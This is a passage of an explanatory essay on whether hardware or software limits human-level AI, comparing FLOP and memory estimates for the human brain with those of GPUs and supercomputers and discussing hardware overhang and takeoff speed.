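# Is software or hardware the limit on human-level AI?

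## What it means for software or hardware to be the limit

Human-level AI is a system that can do the range of intellectual work a competent adult can, about as well and as fast. It needs hardware, meaning machines with enough speed and memory, and software, meaning the programs and learned numbers those machines use. Researchers have disagreed since the 1950s over which of the two is lacking. Some hold that computers became powerful enough long ago and that nobody has yet found the right program. Others expect human-level AI to arrive roughly when cheap machines match the brain's computing power. The dispute is hard to settle partly because "enough hardware" can mean enough to run a finished system, to train one, or to discover how to build one, and these amounts differ enormously.

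### Running, training and research

Computing work is commonly measured in FLOP, or floating point operations. Each is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of decimal numbers. FLOP counts total operations, while FLOP/s measures how many a machine performs each second. *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (Carlsmith, 2020), which summarises a study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gives figures for two machines. A V100, a graphics processor that then cost about $10,000, performs up to about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. The supercomputer Fugaku, which cost about $1 billion, performs about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, as much as 4,000 V100s. A high-end gaming card in a home computer now comes close to a V100. Clusters have also grown, and 100,000 recent AI chips at around 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each have a nominal peak near 10²⁰ FLOP/s.

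A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its parameters are the numbers set by training. Each token takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter, because every parameter in use takes part in one multiplication and one addition. Only active parameters count because some models use just a fraction of their parameters for any one token. The estimate leaves out the compute needed to relate a token to the text before it, which grows with the length of the text. By this estimate, a model with 100 billion active parameters uses 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token. At ten tokens a second, which is faster than most people talk, its running compute is 2 × 10¹² FLOP/s, or 2% of the V100's peak. Carlsmith warns that speed is only part of the requirement. At two bytes per parameter, these parameters fill 200 gigabytes, far more than the V100's memory holds.

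Training compute is the total FLOP used to produce the finished system. Suppose developers train the same model on 10 trillion tokens. Training takes about three times as much compute per token as running the model, because the machine must also work out how to correct each parameter, so the total comes to 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At peak speed, the V100 would take about 1,900 years to do this, and Fugaku just under six months. Training also takes far more compute than running in systems that don't work with language. AlphaGo Zero, a Go program by the company DeepMind, played about 5 million games in training, by Carlsmith's count. Research compute is the additional compute used in experiments to discover better methods, including the many experiments that fail.

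### When an input binds

An input is a binding constraint if having more of it, while the other inputs stay fixed, would bring the result sooner or make it better. Two thought experiments help apply this definition.

One test is to imagine today's machines running the best program they possibly could. If the result is a human-level system, hardware does not limit the running of one. But this test would identify software as the limit for almost any hardware. *Taboo compute overhang*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong printed with its replies, contains this objection: with arbitrarily good methods, people could train human-level AI on very little hardware, so it doesn't matter whether present machines would suffice for an ideal program. On this view, forecasts should consider how much hardware a laboratory could use with methods at a given stage of progress. The objection seems right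 about forecasting, but the test is still useful because a negative result would mean that no improvement in software could make up for the limits of today's machines.

Now suppose developers had a thousand times as much hardware but only today's software. If "software" means a finished program, it would run faster or in more copies but still make the same mistakes. If it means a training method, developers could apply it to a larger network and more data, and might get a better system. People who disagree about the outcome often mean different things by "software".

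History offers rough evidence about whether software or hardware is the limit. Sandberg (2010), in *Why early singularities are softer*, noted that hardware capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970, and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, without a comparable gain in machine intelligence. He granted that faster machines had helped a good deal in chess, text processing and computer vision, but judged that better software often produced larger gains. His evidence stops in 2010, before developers began training neural networks on very large clusters, so it misses the period that would best test his claim.

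Both inputs can bind at once. Economists often describe such cases with a formula in which two inputs substitute for each other imperfectly, and Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, from a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, applies one to the pace of software progress. Let K be research compute and L the labour of researchers, each as a multiple of its present amount. With equal weights, which are an assumption for illustration, the formula reads

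pace = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where ρ expresses how easily one input replaces the other, and a negative ρ means that each needs the other. Take ρ = −0.2, the value behind Forethought's example. A thousandfold increase in labour alone speeds progress up about 10 times, and so does a thousandfold increase in compute alone. The two together speed it up 1,000 times. Unlimited labour on fixed compute reaches a ceiling of 32, in line with the figure of about 30 that Forethought reports. The ceiling is very sensitive to ρ, however: it is about 1,000 at −0.1 and only 4 at −0.5. The model makes plain how two constraints can coexist, but a specific ceiling deserves no more confidence than the estimate of ρ behind it.

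### The argument in premises

The claim that present computers could already run a human-level mind rests on four premises.

1. The brain does the work of a competent adult with a computing capacity C, in FLOP/s.
2. Only a share s of C serves the tasks in question.
3. Machines with a capacity above sC exist.
4. Some program could use those machines about as efficiently as the brain uses itself.

If all four hold, existing machines could run a human-level system. The premises also trade off against one another. If M is the machine's capacity and e is the program's efficiency relative to the brain's, the condition is M × e ≥ s × C. A program ten times as efficient as the brain needs a tenth of the hardware, and one less efficient than the brain needs more. AI Impacts, a project that collects evidence for AI forecasts, makes the same point informally in *Human-level hardware timeline* (2017),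 which says that if either hardware or software is better than the brain's, the other may be worse.

The condition gives very different answers even when the values of C, s and e are not extreme. With C at 10¹⁵, s at one tenth and e at 1, a single V100 is fast enough. With C at 10¹⁷, s at 1 and e at one hundredth, the system needs 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, or 25 Fugakus.

C is hard to define. Carlsmith compared the problem to counting the bricks in an old bridge. The count shows how many bricks are enough to build a bridge, but not the minimum, and if the old bridge is steel, no single number of bricks is equivalent to it. He therefore looked for amounts of compute large enough to do the brain's tasks. He thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough, and gave a less than 10% chance that the tasks require more than 10²¹ FLOP/s.

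Whether suitable machines exist depends on how much they can cost. A billion-dollar computer might run one artificial mind as a demonstration long before anyone could run one for the price of a salary. AI Impacts counts hardware as human-level only when it matches the brain's computations for no more than a human costs. If a human costs very roughly $100 an hour, a computer that runs around the clock for three years, as long as one often lasts, could cost up to $2.6 million. In 2017, AI Impacts estimated a 30% chance that hardware had already met this standard.

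The philosopher David Chalmers offers the most general argument that a suitable program is possible. In *The Singularity* (2010), he argues that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to emulate it closely, and that the emulation would be an AI. If he is right, at least one program exists that can do what the brain does. That program may be very inefficient, since simulating the brain in extreme detail would take enormous computing power, as Carlsmith notes. The argument therefore leaves e almost entirely open.

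Even if all four premises are true, it follows only that machines could run such a system. The claim that only software is missing also assumes that developers can find and produce the program with the computing power they already have. In the early decades of the field, the difference between these claims looked small, because writing a program took people's time but very little computing power. Machine learning changed this. In Carlsmith's account, training turns computation and data into software that nobody would know how to write directly. If only a very large training run can produce the missing program, developers without enough hardware for that run will lack the software, even if their machines could run it.

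### Positions since 1955

The view that software is the limit dates back to the document that named the field, *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (1955). In it, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues accepted that the computers of the day might be too slow and have too little memory to simulate many higher functions of the brain, yet wrote that "the major obstacle is not lack of machine capacity" but people's inability to write programs that took full advantage of it.

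John McCarthy held this view for half a century. In *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, McCarthy (2007) wrote that he thought the computers of 30 years earlier were fast enough, if only people knew how to program them. The Cray-1, among the fastest machines of 1977, peaked at about 1.6 × 10⁸ FLOP/s. If the relevant capacity of the brain is 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, a program matching it on a Cray-1 would have to be about six million times as efficient as the brain. That is believable for narrow tasks. For example, repeating back a string of digits is trivial for a very limited computer, even though it correlates with other mental abilities in people. But nobody has shown such efficiency across the whole range of adult work.

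McCarthy argued that whenever people outdo computers at a task, or computers need a great deal of computation to keep up, this shows that the designers do not understand the mechanisms the task requires. His example was chess programs, which substituted large amounts of computation for understanding. The weakness of this test is that no success through faster hardware could count against it, because each one would be further proof that the designers lacked understanding.

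Forecasters such as the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil asked when affordable machines would match the brain. Carlsmith points out that both recognised the need for software and had further arguments for expecting it, so they did not believe that hardware alone would think. They based their dates on hardware and expected the software to follow soon after. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge expected a longer delay. He wrote in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* in 1993 that it was probably foolish to expect a human equivalent before the hardware existed, but that developing the software would involve false starts and experimentation, so self-aware machines would come only once hardware was substantially more powerful than the brain. Chalmers went further and called software the biggest bottleneck, which made hardware trends a poor guide to when human-level AI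 would arrive. He wrote in 2010 that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms.

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) draws on much of the same history as McCarthy but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. McCarthy regarded massive search in chess as a failure to understand the game, while Rich Sutton, a researcher in reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward), saw it as the method that works. Sutton described researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and vision who built their own knowledge of the subject into a program, saw it improve, and then watched it stall while a more general method overtook it by using more computing. In a speech competition of the 1970s, for instance, statistical methods that did much more computation beat programs with built-in knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract. The two kinds of method that seem to keep improving as computing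 grows are search, which examines many possible continuations, and learning.

The four histories in Sutton's essay suggest that hardware and software multiply each other's value, though the essay is sometimes misread as claiming that only hardware matters. In each history, someone first had to find a method that could make good use of more computing, which is a software discovery. The histories also cannot show what fraction of progress came from computing, because there are only four and Sutton chose them.

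### Why the order of arrival matters

If software is the last piece to arrive, its effects may be sudden. In *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg (2010) began with the forecasters' argument that cheap processing power beyond the brain's would arrive within several decades, that the software would probably follow within another two decades, and that human-level AI would therefore exist before 2060. Critics usually dispute the claim that the software would follow so soon, and the paper examines what would happen if they are right.

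Sandberg's summary of their talk starts from the premise that the amount of machine intelligence in the world is proportional to the hardware available to run it, since more hardware can make AIs faster, more powerful or more numerous. If hardware is the limit, the first human-level AI appears on the largest machine its builders can afford, little capacity is left for copies, and machine intelligence then grows at the same pace as hardware. If software is the limit, hardware improves beyond what human-level AI needs while researchers wait for an insight. Once they have it, the existing hardware can run a great many copies at once. Someone optimistic about software should therefore expect an early, gradual transition, while a pessimist should expect a late, sharp one. Sandberg thought a sharp transition dangerous because it would leave societies unprepared, allow little time to make the systems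 docile and reward whoever moved first.

The spare capacity in the late case is called a hardware overhang, meaning that machines are already fast enough and only the software is missing. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* adds that there must be enough hardware to run many powerful systems, and that its owners must be able to divert it to them. Others use the term differently. LessWrong's *Computing Overhang* applies it to new algorithms that use existing computers far more efficiently, and *Taboo compute overhang* suggests reserving it for cases where developers could quickly scale up the largest training runs.

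The step from "late" to "abrupt" is less certain than it looks. It assumes that builders are limited by the computing power needed to run the first system, but trained systems need more for training, and the training hardware is still there afterwards. *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* (devrandom, 2024) estimates that if a system resembles a language model, the hardware that trained it could run millions of copies. In the example above, Fugaku could run 200,000 copies at ten tokens a second after spending six months training the model. The size of the model cancels out of this calculation. So a hardware-limited AI could also arrive with enough hardware to run many copies, contrary to Shulman and Sandberg's conclusion that its arrival would be gradual. The exceptions are systems that need a lot of computing power to run compared with what was needed to make them. If the model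 needed a thousand times as many tokens for each piece of work, Fugaku could run only the equivalent of 200 workers. A brain emulation, which is made by scanning instead of training, might need the whole of the largest machine.

Late software need not arrive all at once, either. If programs improve gradually, weaker systems will put the spare hardware to profitable use along the way, and the last improvement will add less. Sandberg expected otherwise because he thought progress depends on rare insights and on experiments that must run one after another, so that 10,000 researchers in one year probably cannot do what 1,000 do in ten. But this weakens his own conclusion, because if extra researchers add little to the pace of discovery, a sudden supply of artificial ones will also add little when they try to improve AI further, except where they gain by thinking faster. Their copies would also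 compete with their experiments for machines. They could still change the economy quickly by doing ordinary work.

Abrupt change also doesn't depend on idle hardware. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* describes a loop in which AI systems do AI research and improve their software, which makes them better at research, so capability rises even if the amount of hardware stays fixed. Whether the loop would accelerate or die out depends on how hard each improvement is to find and how much research compute it requires. A hardware-limited system that arrived early could start the loop just as a later system could.

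## How much computing and memory the brain amounts to

The argument that present machines could run a human-level mind starts from C, the computing capacity of the brain. Published estimates range from about 10¹² to 10⁴³ operations a second. Only a few of those 31 factors of ten come from disagreement over measurements, such as the number of connections in the brain. Most come from different choices about which brain processes a machine would have to copy.

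### What "the brain's FLOP/s" could mean

A computer has a FLOP/s rating because engineers built it to do arithmetic and can count its operations. The brain has no comparable operation to count. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) sorts the possible meanings of a brain's "equivalent" FLOP/s into four groups and finds a difficulty with each. The first is the least computing that could do the brain's tasks by any method, which can't be worked out from a single example such as the brain. The second is the computing needed to do those tasks in a brain-like way, which requires a standard of likeness that isn't arbitrary. The third is the computing needed by a program that people could realistically find, which depends on what training and engineering can achieve. The fourth is a comparison with manufactured computers, which Carlsmith thinks either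 turns into a question about minimum or brain-like computing or has problems of its own.

Carlsmith asks how much computing power would be enough for a machine to do any cognitive task that a brain can do. His examples include solving a complex software problem within an hour, and reviewing a paper for *Nature* within a week about as well as an average reviewer. He considers only inputs and outputs, so it doesn't matter whether the machine is conscious or whether the brain does anything resembling arithmetic. He also assumes that the machine has enough memory and moves data fast enough to keep its processors busy.

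Paul Christiano, who advised Carlsmith, expected this amount to be close to the minimum for at least some tasks, because he thought the brain does them about as efficiently as possible and uses most of its resources on them. Carlsmith did not investigate this. If Christiano is right, better programming could not greatly reduce the hardware needed for the full range of human work.

### Counting signals between neurons

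Carlsmith puts the most weight on the mechanistic method, which estimates the computing needed to model the brain's parts in enough detail to reproduce its abilities.

A neuron fires by sending an electrical pulse, or spike, down a long fibre, which branches and meets other neurons at junctions called synapses. A spike that reaches a synapse can release chemicals that raise or lower the voltage of the receiving cell. The size of the change depends on the strength of the synapse, called its weight. If the voltage rises far enough, the receiving cell fires too. Carlsmith reasons that a process inside a cell can affect behaviour only by changing the signals the cell sends to others. A model that reproduced every cell's signals would therefore match the brain's performance, even if it left out most of the chemistry.

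The cost of modelling the synapses is a product of three factors:

synapses × spikes per second × FLOP per spike at a synapse

The low values of the factors give 10¹⁴ × 0.1 × 1 = 10¹³ FLOP/s, and the high values give 10¹⁵ × 1 × 100 = 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

The estimate of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses in the brain comes from multiplying roughly 10¹¹ neurons by an average of 1,000 to 10,000 synapses each. The neuron count is fairly secure, at about 86 billion. Synapses are harder to count because they are visible only under an electron microscope and begin to decay soon after death. Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, argues for the low end in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023). He traced the figure of 10¹⁵ to an unexplained number in a lecture and to a calculation that rounded up several times and assumed every neuron has as many synapses as the large pyramidal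 cells of the cortex.

Evidence for the rate of spikes comes from recordings and from the brain's energy supply. Neurons can fire more than 100 times a second, but recordings in living animals usually find averages between 0.01 and 10. Even these averages may be too high, since electrodes tend to pick up the most active cells. Carlsmith relies mainly on a 2003 study of energy use by Peter Lennie, who calculated that the energy supply allows neurons in the cortex about 0.16 spikes a second on average, or 0.94 under assumptions that all understate the energy a spike uses. An average of 1.8 would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses. The rate is the best supported of the three factors because the energy limit holds whatever neurons compute. Still, many of the experts Carlsmith consulted worked with rates of 1 to 10, and a rate of 10 would raise the top of his range to 10¹⁸.

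The estimate of FLOP per spike depends mostly on a judgement about what can be left out. In the simplest model, a spike either arrives or doesn't, so the machine only has to do one addition, of the synapse's weight to the receiving cell's voltage. The addition need not be precise. Studies mostly find that synapses have only a few bits' worth of distinct strengths, so Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit numbers would be enough, where a standard FLOP uses 32 bits. For his high estimate, he starts from the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar's estimate that it takes 40 FLOP to reproduce how a synapse's effect rises and fades over about 20 milliseconds. He then rounds up to 100 to allow for anything he has missed, so no measurement supports the top of the range.

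The calculation also assumes that a synapse needs no computation when no spike arrives. A simulation that updated every synapse each millisecond, whether or not a spike had arrived, would make 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ updates a second, and each update could take several FLOP.

A full model must also work out when each neuron fires. The brain has thousands of times fewer neurons than synapses, but the model may have to recalculate each neuron's state thousands of times between spikes, so this can take as much computation as the synapses do. If each neuron follows the simple rule common in artificial neural networks and is recalculated every 10 milliseconds, this takes 10¹³ FLOP/s for the whole brain. A model by the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich, which reproduces many firing patterns seen in real cells, takes about 10¹⁵. The Hodgkin–Huxley equations, the classic description of the currents through a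 neuron's membrane, take about 10¹⁷. Carlsmith thinks these equations include more detail than the brain's tasks require and uses them as his upper figure.

He thinks dendrites, the branches on which a neuron receives most of its signals, are probably the largest uncertainty about firing, because they can process signals before passing them on. Dario Amodei, then an adviser to Open Philanthropy, suggested a reason this processing can add only a limited amount of computation. Suppose a neuron sums 1,000 inputs and applies one nonlinear function, such as a threshold, that takes 10 FLOP. The total is 1,010 FLOP. If ten branches each sum 100 inputs and apply their own function before the cell body combines the results, the total is 1,120. A neuron cannot have more branches than inputs, so the total can rise only about elevenfold. But this holds only if the model already uses a FLOP on every input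 at every time step. If it uses FLOP only when spikes arrive, recalculating hundreds of branches every millisecond could multiply the total by 100 or 1,000.

The most specific evidence for a very high figure comes from Beniaguev and colleagues, who in 2020 trained artificial networks to predict the output of a detailed computer model of one cortical neuron. They needed a seven-layer network, which Carlsmith estimates takes 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. For 10¹¹ neurons, the total is 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. When the researchers removed the currents of one type of receptor from the detailed model, a far smaller network with one hidden layer was enough. Carlsmith gives the result limited weight. A more thorough search might find a smaller network, and the researchers aimed to predict both voltage and individual spikes to the millisecond, which the brain's tasks may not need. Also, being hard to predict doesn't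 prove that something does useful computation, since a hurricane may take a supercomputer to predict but can't do a supercomputer's work. The researchers proposed a better test, which is to teach one living neuron a task that such a network can do, such as recognising handwritten digits.

Learning also takes computation, and the brain can learn new jobs. Simple rules that strengthen or weaken a synapse based on the activity on both sides take perhaps 3 to 5 FLOP per update. Gradient descent, the method behind most modern machine learning, takes roughly twice as much computation as running a network that does not learn, and three of the experts favoured an overhead of about this size. Carlsmith expects other processes to add little. Glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, are about as numerous as neurons, but by one estimate each uses only 3% as much energy as a neuron. The electric fields between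 cells shift a neuron's voltage by less than 0.5 millivolts, while a neuron typically needs a rise of about 15 millivolts to fire.

All of this depends on simplified models being good enough, which nobody had shown for a whole nervous system when Carlsmith wrote. Biologists have had a map of the connections among the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* since 1986, but no simulation had reproduced the worm's behavior across a wide range of conditions. Carlsmith does not think a shortage of FLOP/s is the main obstacle. Neuroscientists may also lack the right methods of analysis. In 2017, Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard neuroscience techniques to a simulated microprocessor and could not meaningfully explain how it processes information, even though they could observe and change everything in it.

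### Limits from energy and communication

Physics can put an upper limit on the brain's computing even if we don't know how the brain works. Landauer's principle gives the minimum heat any device must release when it erases one bit of information, which is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at body temperature. The brain uses about 20 watts, so it can erase at most 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. Carlsmith cites a calculation by Anders Sandberg that gives about 2 × 10²² because it uses a smaller minimum energy per bit.

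Carlsmith thinks it unlikely that the brain's tasks require more FLOP/s than a limit based on Landauer's principle suggests, though he does not consider the argument conclusive. One weakness is that the principle limits only the erasure of information, and a process that erases very little, such as a swinging pendulum, can still take a lot of arithmetic to simulate.

The limit is probably also far too high to serve as an estimate. Byrnes points out that a nerve fibre spends energy along its whole length to move a spike, which involves no irreversible computation. In 1998, Laughlin and colleagues estimated that synapses and cells use 10⁵ to 10⁸ times the thermodynamic minimum energy for the information they handle. If those ratios held throughout the brain, the limit would fall to between 7 × 10¹³ and 7 × 10¹⁶ bits a second, which is close to the range from counting spikes.

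The communication method is based on how much information the brain moves around. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* uses a measure designed for supercomputers, traversed edges per second (TEPS). In the benchmark, a computer searches a huge random network by following the links between its points, and its score is the number of links it follows each second. A brain can't run the test, so AI Impacts counts each spike crossing a synapse as following one link. It multiplies 1.8 to 3.2 × 10¹⁴ synapses by 0.1 to 2 spikes a second and gets 0.18 to 6.4 × 10¹⁴ TEPS. The fastest machine on the benchmark in November 2014 reached 2.3 × 10¹³ TEPS, slightly above the bottom of that range.

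This comparison assumes that the brain's network is similar enough to the benchmark's. Points in the benchmark have 32 links each on average, while neurons have thousands. AI Impacts expects this difference to matter little, because the time needed for the benchmark's search depends mainly on the total number of links. The comparison also leaves out any communication within neurons.

The TEPS figure uses the same two factors as the mechanistic method, synapses and spikes, so an error in either would affect both, although AI Impacts describes the measure as a relatively independent complement to estimates of computation. The few computers that AI Impacts compared had about 600 FLOP/s per TEPS, and Carlsmith reports that this ratio puts the brain at about 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. But the ratio reflects how engineers balance arithmetic and communication in supercomputers, and there is no particular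 reason to think that a spike at a synapse does 600 FLOP of work. The TEPS figure is more useful as a reminder that a machine with enough FLOP/s may still be too slow at moving data.

Carlsmith relies mainly on the mechanistic method to judge that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough. That leaves up to a 50% chance that more is needed, but he puts the chance of needing more than 10²¹ at less than 10%. His median for one type of brain model is also about 10¹⁵. He finds the reasons for going below 10¹³ stronger than those for going above 10¹⁷. For example, he notes that many neurons seem to duplicate one another's work, and that evolution could not redesign the brain from scratch. However, he warns that the way he found his experts may have favoured people sympathetic to low figures.

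### Why the estimates differ so much

The machine-learning researcher Tim Dettmers made one of the highest well-known estimates in a 2015 blog post comparing the brain with deep learning. Others come from Kurzweil and from a 2008 study by Sandberg and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which examined what it would take to emulate a brain at different levels of detail. Carlsmith gives the totals for all three.

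| Estimate | Operations per second | What mainly sets it |
|---|---|---|
| Byrnes | At most 10¹⁴ | About one FLOP for each spike at a synapse |
| Carlsmith | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ | 1 to 100 FLOP for each spike at a synapse |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 200 calculations a second at every connection |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, spiking network | 10¹⁸ | Regular updates for every synapse |
| Kurzweil, 2005 upper bound | 10¹⁹ | 1,000 calculations for each signal |
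| Dettmers | 10²¹ | Computation inside dendrites |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, cell metabolism | 10²⁵ | Chemistry inside each cell |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, single molecules | 10⁴³ | Random behaviour of every molecule |

Kurzweil's upper bound is 100,000 times Byrnes's, although both start from 10¹⁴ synapses. A factor of 100 comes from the signalling rate. Kurzweil assumed that a connection can carry a new signal every five milliseconds, which gives about 10¹⁶ signals a second, while Byrnes allows at most 10¹⁴. The remaining factor of 1,000 comes from the calculations Kurzweil added for each signal to cover interactions in dendrites. The evidence on the rate clearly favours Byrnes. Kurzweil's figure is how fast a connection could work, and Lennie calculated that neurons averaging just 13 spikes a second would use more energy than the whole body does.

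Sandberg and Bostrom's figure for a spiking network is ten times the top of Carlsmith's range because they update synapses at every time step, whether or not a spike arrives. Carlsmith notes that the figure seems inconsistent with their method, which multiplies 10¹⁵ synapses by 10 FLOP and 1,000 steps a second and should give 10¹⁹ FLOP per second. The larger increases in Sandberg and Bostrom's list come from adding new kinds of detail. In an informal poll at a 2007 workshop, most participants thought an emulation would need a level of detail between a spiking network and the full chemistry of the cell, which differ in computing requirements by a factor of ten million. The workshop was about emulating whole brains, so it probably attracted people with particular views on the matter.

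Dettmers objected that Kurzweil had relied on the neuroscience of 2005 and missed discoveries that raised estimates of the brain's computing power by many orders of magnitude. He focused on spikes that arise within dendrites, and argued that they make a single neuron comparable to a small image-recognition network with two convolutional layers. He called his result a lower bound because it left out proteins and genes. He gives the adult brain 10 trillion synapses, although his averages per neuron imply more than 10¹⁵. His total is a million times Carlsmith's best guess because of the computing he counts inside each neuron, as in the calculation based on Beniaguev and colleagues, and not because of his synapse count.

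Carlsmith cites recordings in which dendrites spiked five to ten times as often as cell bodies. But the total computing needed depends heavily on how often a machine must recalculate the dendrites' state. If each of 10¹¹ neurons had 100 dendritic branches that each spiked ten times a second, the brain would produce 10¹⁴ dendritic spikes a second, about as many as the ordinary spikes that arrive at synapses. The total would reach 10²¹ FLOP per second only if each dendritic spike required ten million FLOP. That figure is believable only if a machine has to track the voltages in every dendrite almost continuously, and nobody has shown that the brain's tasks require this.

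The brain probably doesn't depend on the exact timing of most spikes. In a large simulation by Izhikevich and Gerald Edelman, adding one spike among millions completely changed, within half a second, which neurons were firing. Yet random events in real neurons shift the timing of spikes all the time without disrupting thought. Some circuits do depend on exact timing, such as those that barn owls use to locate sounds.

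### Copying neurons or doing their work

The higher estimates are mostly of the computation needed to simulate neurons. A program that did the same job in another way could need much less. Byrnes points out that a laptop can multiply two numbers directly, or it can simulate every transistor of a pocket calculator multiplying them, which takes orders of magnitude longer.

Emulators for old game consoles need much more computing power as they become more accurate, even though the player sees more or less the same game. The Super Nintendo of 1990 ran at about 3 megahertz. In the 1990s, 25-megahertz PCs could play its games well enough, with patches for particular games and some errors on screen. A programmer who later wanted a perfectly faithful copy struggled to run it at full speed on a 3-gigahertz PC, which had a thousand times the console's clock speed. Another emulator simulates every component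 of very old games, and in 2011 the fastest PC couldn't use it to run even *Pong*, from 1972, at normal speed.

A few simple nervous systems suggest that something similar is true of biology. One neuron that helps locusts avoid collisions seems to use complicated electrical processes in its dendrites and cell body to take logarithms, multiply and add, which a computer can do directly. About 30 neurons in the stomachs of crabs and their relatives produce rhythms that control muscles, and very different settings of the cells produce almost the same rhythm. But Eve Marder, who studies this circuit, told Carlsmith that its biological details help it change smoothly between rhythms, and that most models fail to reproduce this. A simplified model can match the behaviour that researchers test but miss other functions that depend on the biological details.

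Byrnes suggests that implementing the brain's learning methods directly, instead of simulating neurons, would reduce the computing needed by perhaps a factor of 100, though he says he offers no justification for the number. He does not apply this reduction to his estimate of 10¹⁴, but it is one of his reasons for calling that estimate very conservative. The console example supports the general point better than it supports any particular reduction. Programmers could write emulators that needed relatively little computing because they knew what the console's chips did and which errors players would not notice, and nobody has that knowledge for most of the brain. Even those emulators had to run on machines with several times the console's clock speed.

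This reduction also affects the condition M × e ≥ s × C. If C is the computation needed to simulate neurons, a program that does their work directly has an efficiency e above 1. If C is the computation that program needs, it already includes the reduction, and counting the reduction again in e would make the hardware requirement look a hundred times too small.

### Memory

A processor can calculate only with numbers it can fetch from memory in time. At one byte for each of 10¹⁴ synapses, the brain's weights would fill 100 terabytes, but a detailed simulation can need much more. Izhikevich reported that his simulation would have needed 10,000 terabytes to store its synaptic weights, so he had the computer regenerate the anatomy at every time step.

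Byrnes thinks a person's learned knowledge takes up far less space, and in 2023 he estimated it at no more than about 10 gigabytes. He assumed that roughly a tenth of the cortex stores the kind of knowledge found in a language model, such as grammar, vocabulary and facts. He guessed that GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters, could be compressed to 100 gigabytes and that it held 100 times as much of this knowledge as any person. A tenth of the cortex would then hold about 1 gigabyte, and the whole cortex about 10. As a check, he noted that someone who permanently stored 100 bits every second for 25 years would accumulate 10 gigabytes, which seemed to him, if anything, too much.

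By this estimate, each synapse holds only about a thousandth of a bit. Byrnes offers two reasons why the brain would need so many synapses for so little knowledge. An artificial vision network can learn to detect edges once and use the same parameters across the whole image, but each small patch of the visual cortex probably has to learn this for itself. Synapses also do calculations, not just store information, so a fact used in 1,000 different calculations may need 1,000 synapses.

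Byrnes made two corrections in 2024. After being reminded of people with exceptional memories, he became more comfortable with a limit of 100 gigabytes. Kim Peek, for example, reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. Stored efficiently as text, they would take about 3 gigabytes, but Peek also memorised phone books, which are harder to compress, and he may have remembered how the pages looked. Byrnes also said he had been sloppy about the difference between how much a memory holds and how much it could hold. He now thinks a learning system needs a lot of spare capacity, perhaps to keep track of many unlikely ideas in case evidence for one of them builds up. If so, a machine that learns on the job would need that spare capacity too.

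The estimate still depends on the guess about GPT-3. One reader replied that the estimate comes close to assuming the answer, because it is based on the premise that a 2022 language model already stores everything human-level language requires.

Jacob Cannell, who has written at length about the brain's efficiency, raised a different objection. As Byrnes reports it, compact storage requires extra computing, so a program that squeezed human memory into a few gigabytes would need many more FLOP/s. Izhikevich's simulation made the same trade by regenerating connections it had no room to store. Dense language models also use more computing to save storage, since they use every parameter for every token, while only a small share of the brain's synapses receive a spike at any moment.

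Byrnes replied that if the brain were using extra memory to reduce computing, it should do more thinking per FLOP than GPT-3, but he found that it does less. He estimated that one pass through GPT-3, including the corrections used in training, takes 3 × 10¹¹ FLOP. He allowed 0.3 seconds for a thought, and in that time a tenth of the cortex, working at 10¹³ FLOP/s, does ten times as much computing. However, by the usual rule of 6 FLOP per parameter for a training step, GPT-3 needs about 10¹² FLOP, which reduces its advantage to a factor of three. The comparison also treats one token as equivalent to one thought. These assumptions are too rough to show whether the brain or GPT-3 is more efficient, so the comparison does not refute Cannell's objection.

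Another reply to Byrnes's post was about memory speed. A high-end graphics card of 2022 could do 10¹⁴ FLOP/s or more but read only about 10¹² bytes a second from its memory. The commenter thought a single brain-sized network would have to read one byte for each operation, so running it at 10¹⁴ FLOP/s would require the combined memory speed of 100 such cards. Byrnes thought the problem would disappear if the knowledge fitted into 10 gigabytes, because the card could read all of it 100 times a second. The same memory speed would be enough to read 100 gigabytes ten times a second. He added that people seem to use only a small part of their memory at a time, which is why a hint can bring back something they could not recall.

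Memory is less of a constraint when many minds run together, because a processor can use each weight it fetches for many copies of a network before fetching the next. In a comment on his post *Brain Efficiency*, Cannell estimated that about 1,000 graphics processors could run 1,000 instances of one shared brain-sized network. With 100 gigabytes each, the processors could hold 100 terabytes in total, or one byte for each of 10¹⁴ synapses. If he is right about memory, the smallest practical installation is large, but each mind still needs only about one processor.

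## How much of the brain does work that thinking does not need

The second premise is that only a share s of the brain's capacity C serves intellectual work. The brain also controls breathing, balance and movement, and interprets sights and sounds. A machine that drafts contracts or proves theorems could leave some of this out, so its builders would need hardware with a capacity of only s × C.

The share is a weighted sum over the brain's regions:

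s = w₁n₁ + w₂n₂ + w₃n₃ + …

For each region, w is its share of the brain's computing, and n is the fraction of its work that the machine has to do. If a region does 30% of the brain's computing and the machine has to do a third of that work, the region adds 0.3 × 1/3 = 0.1 to s.

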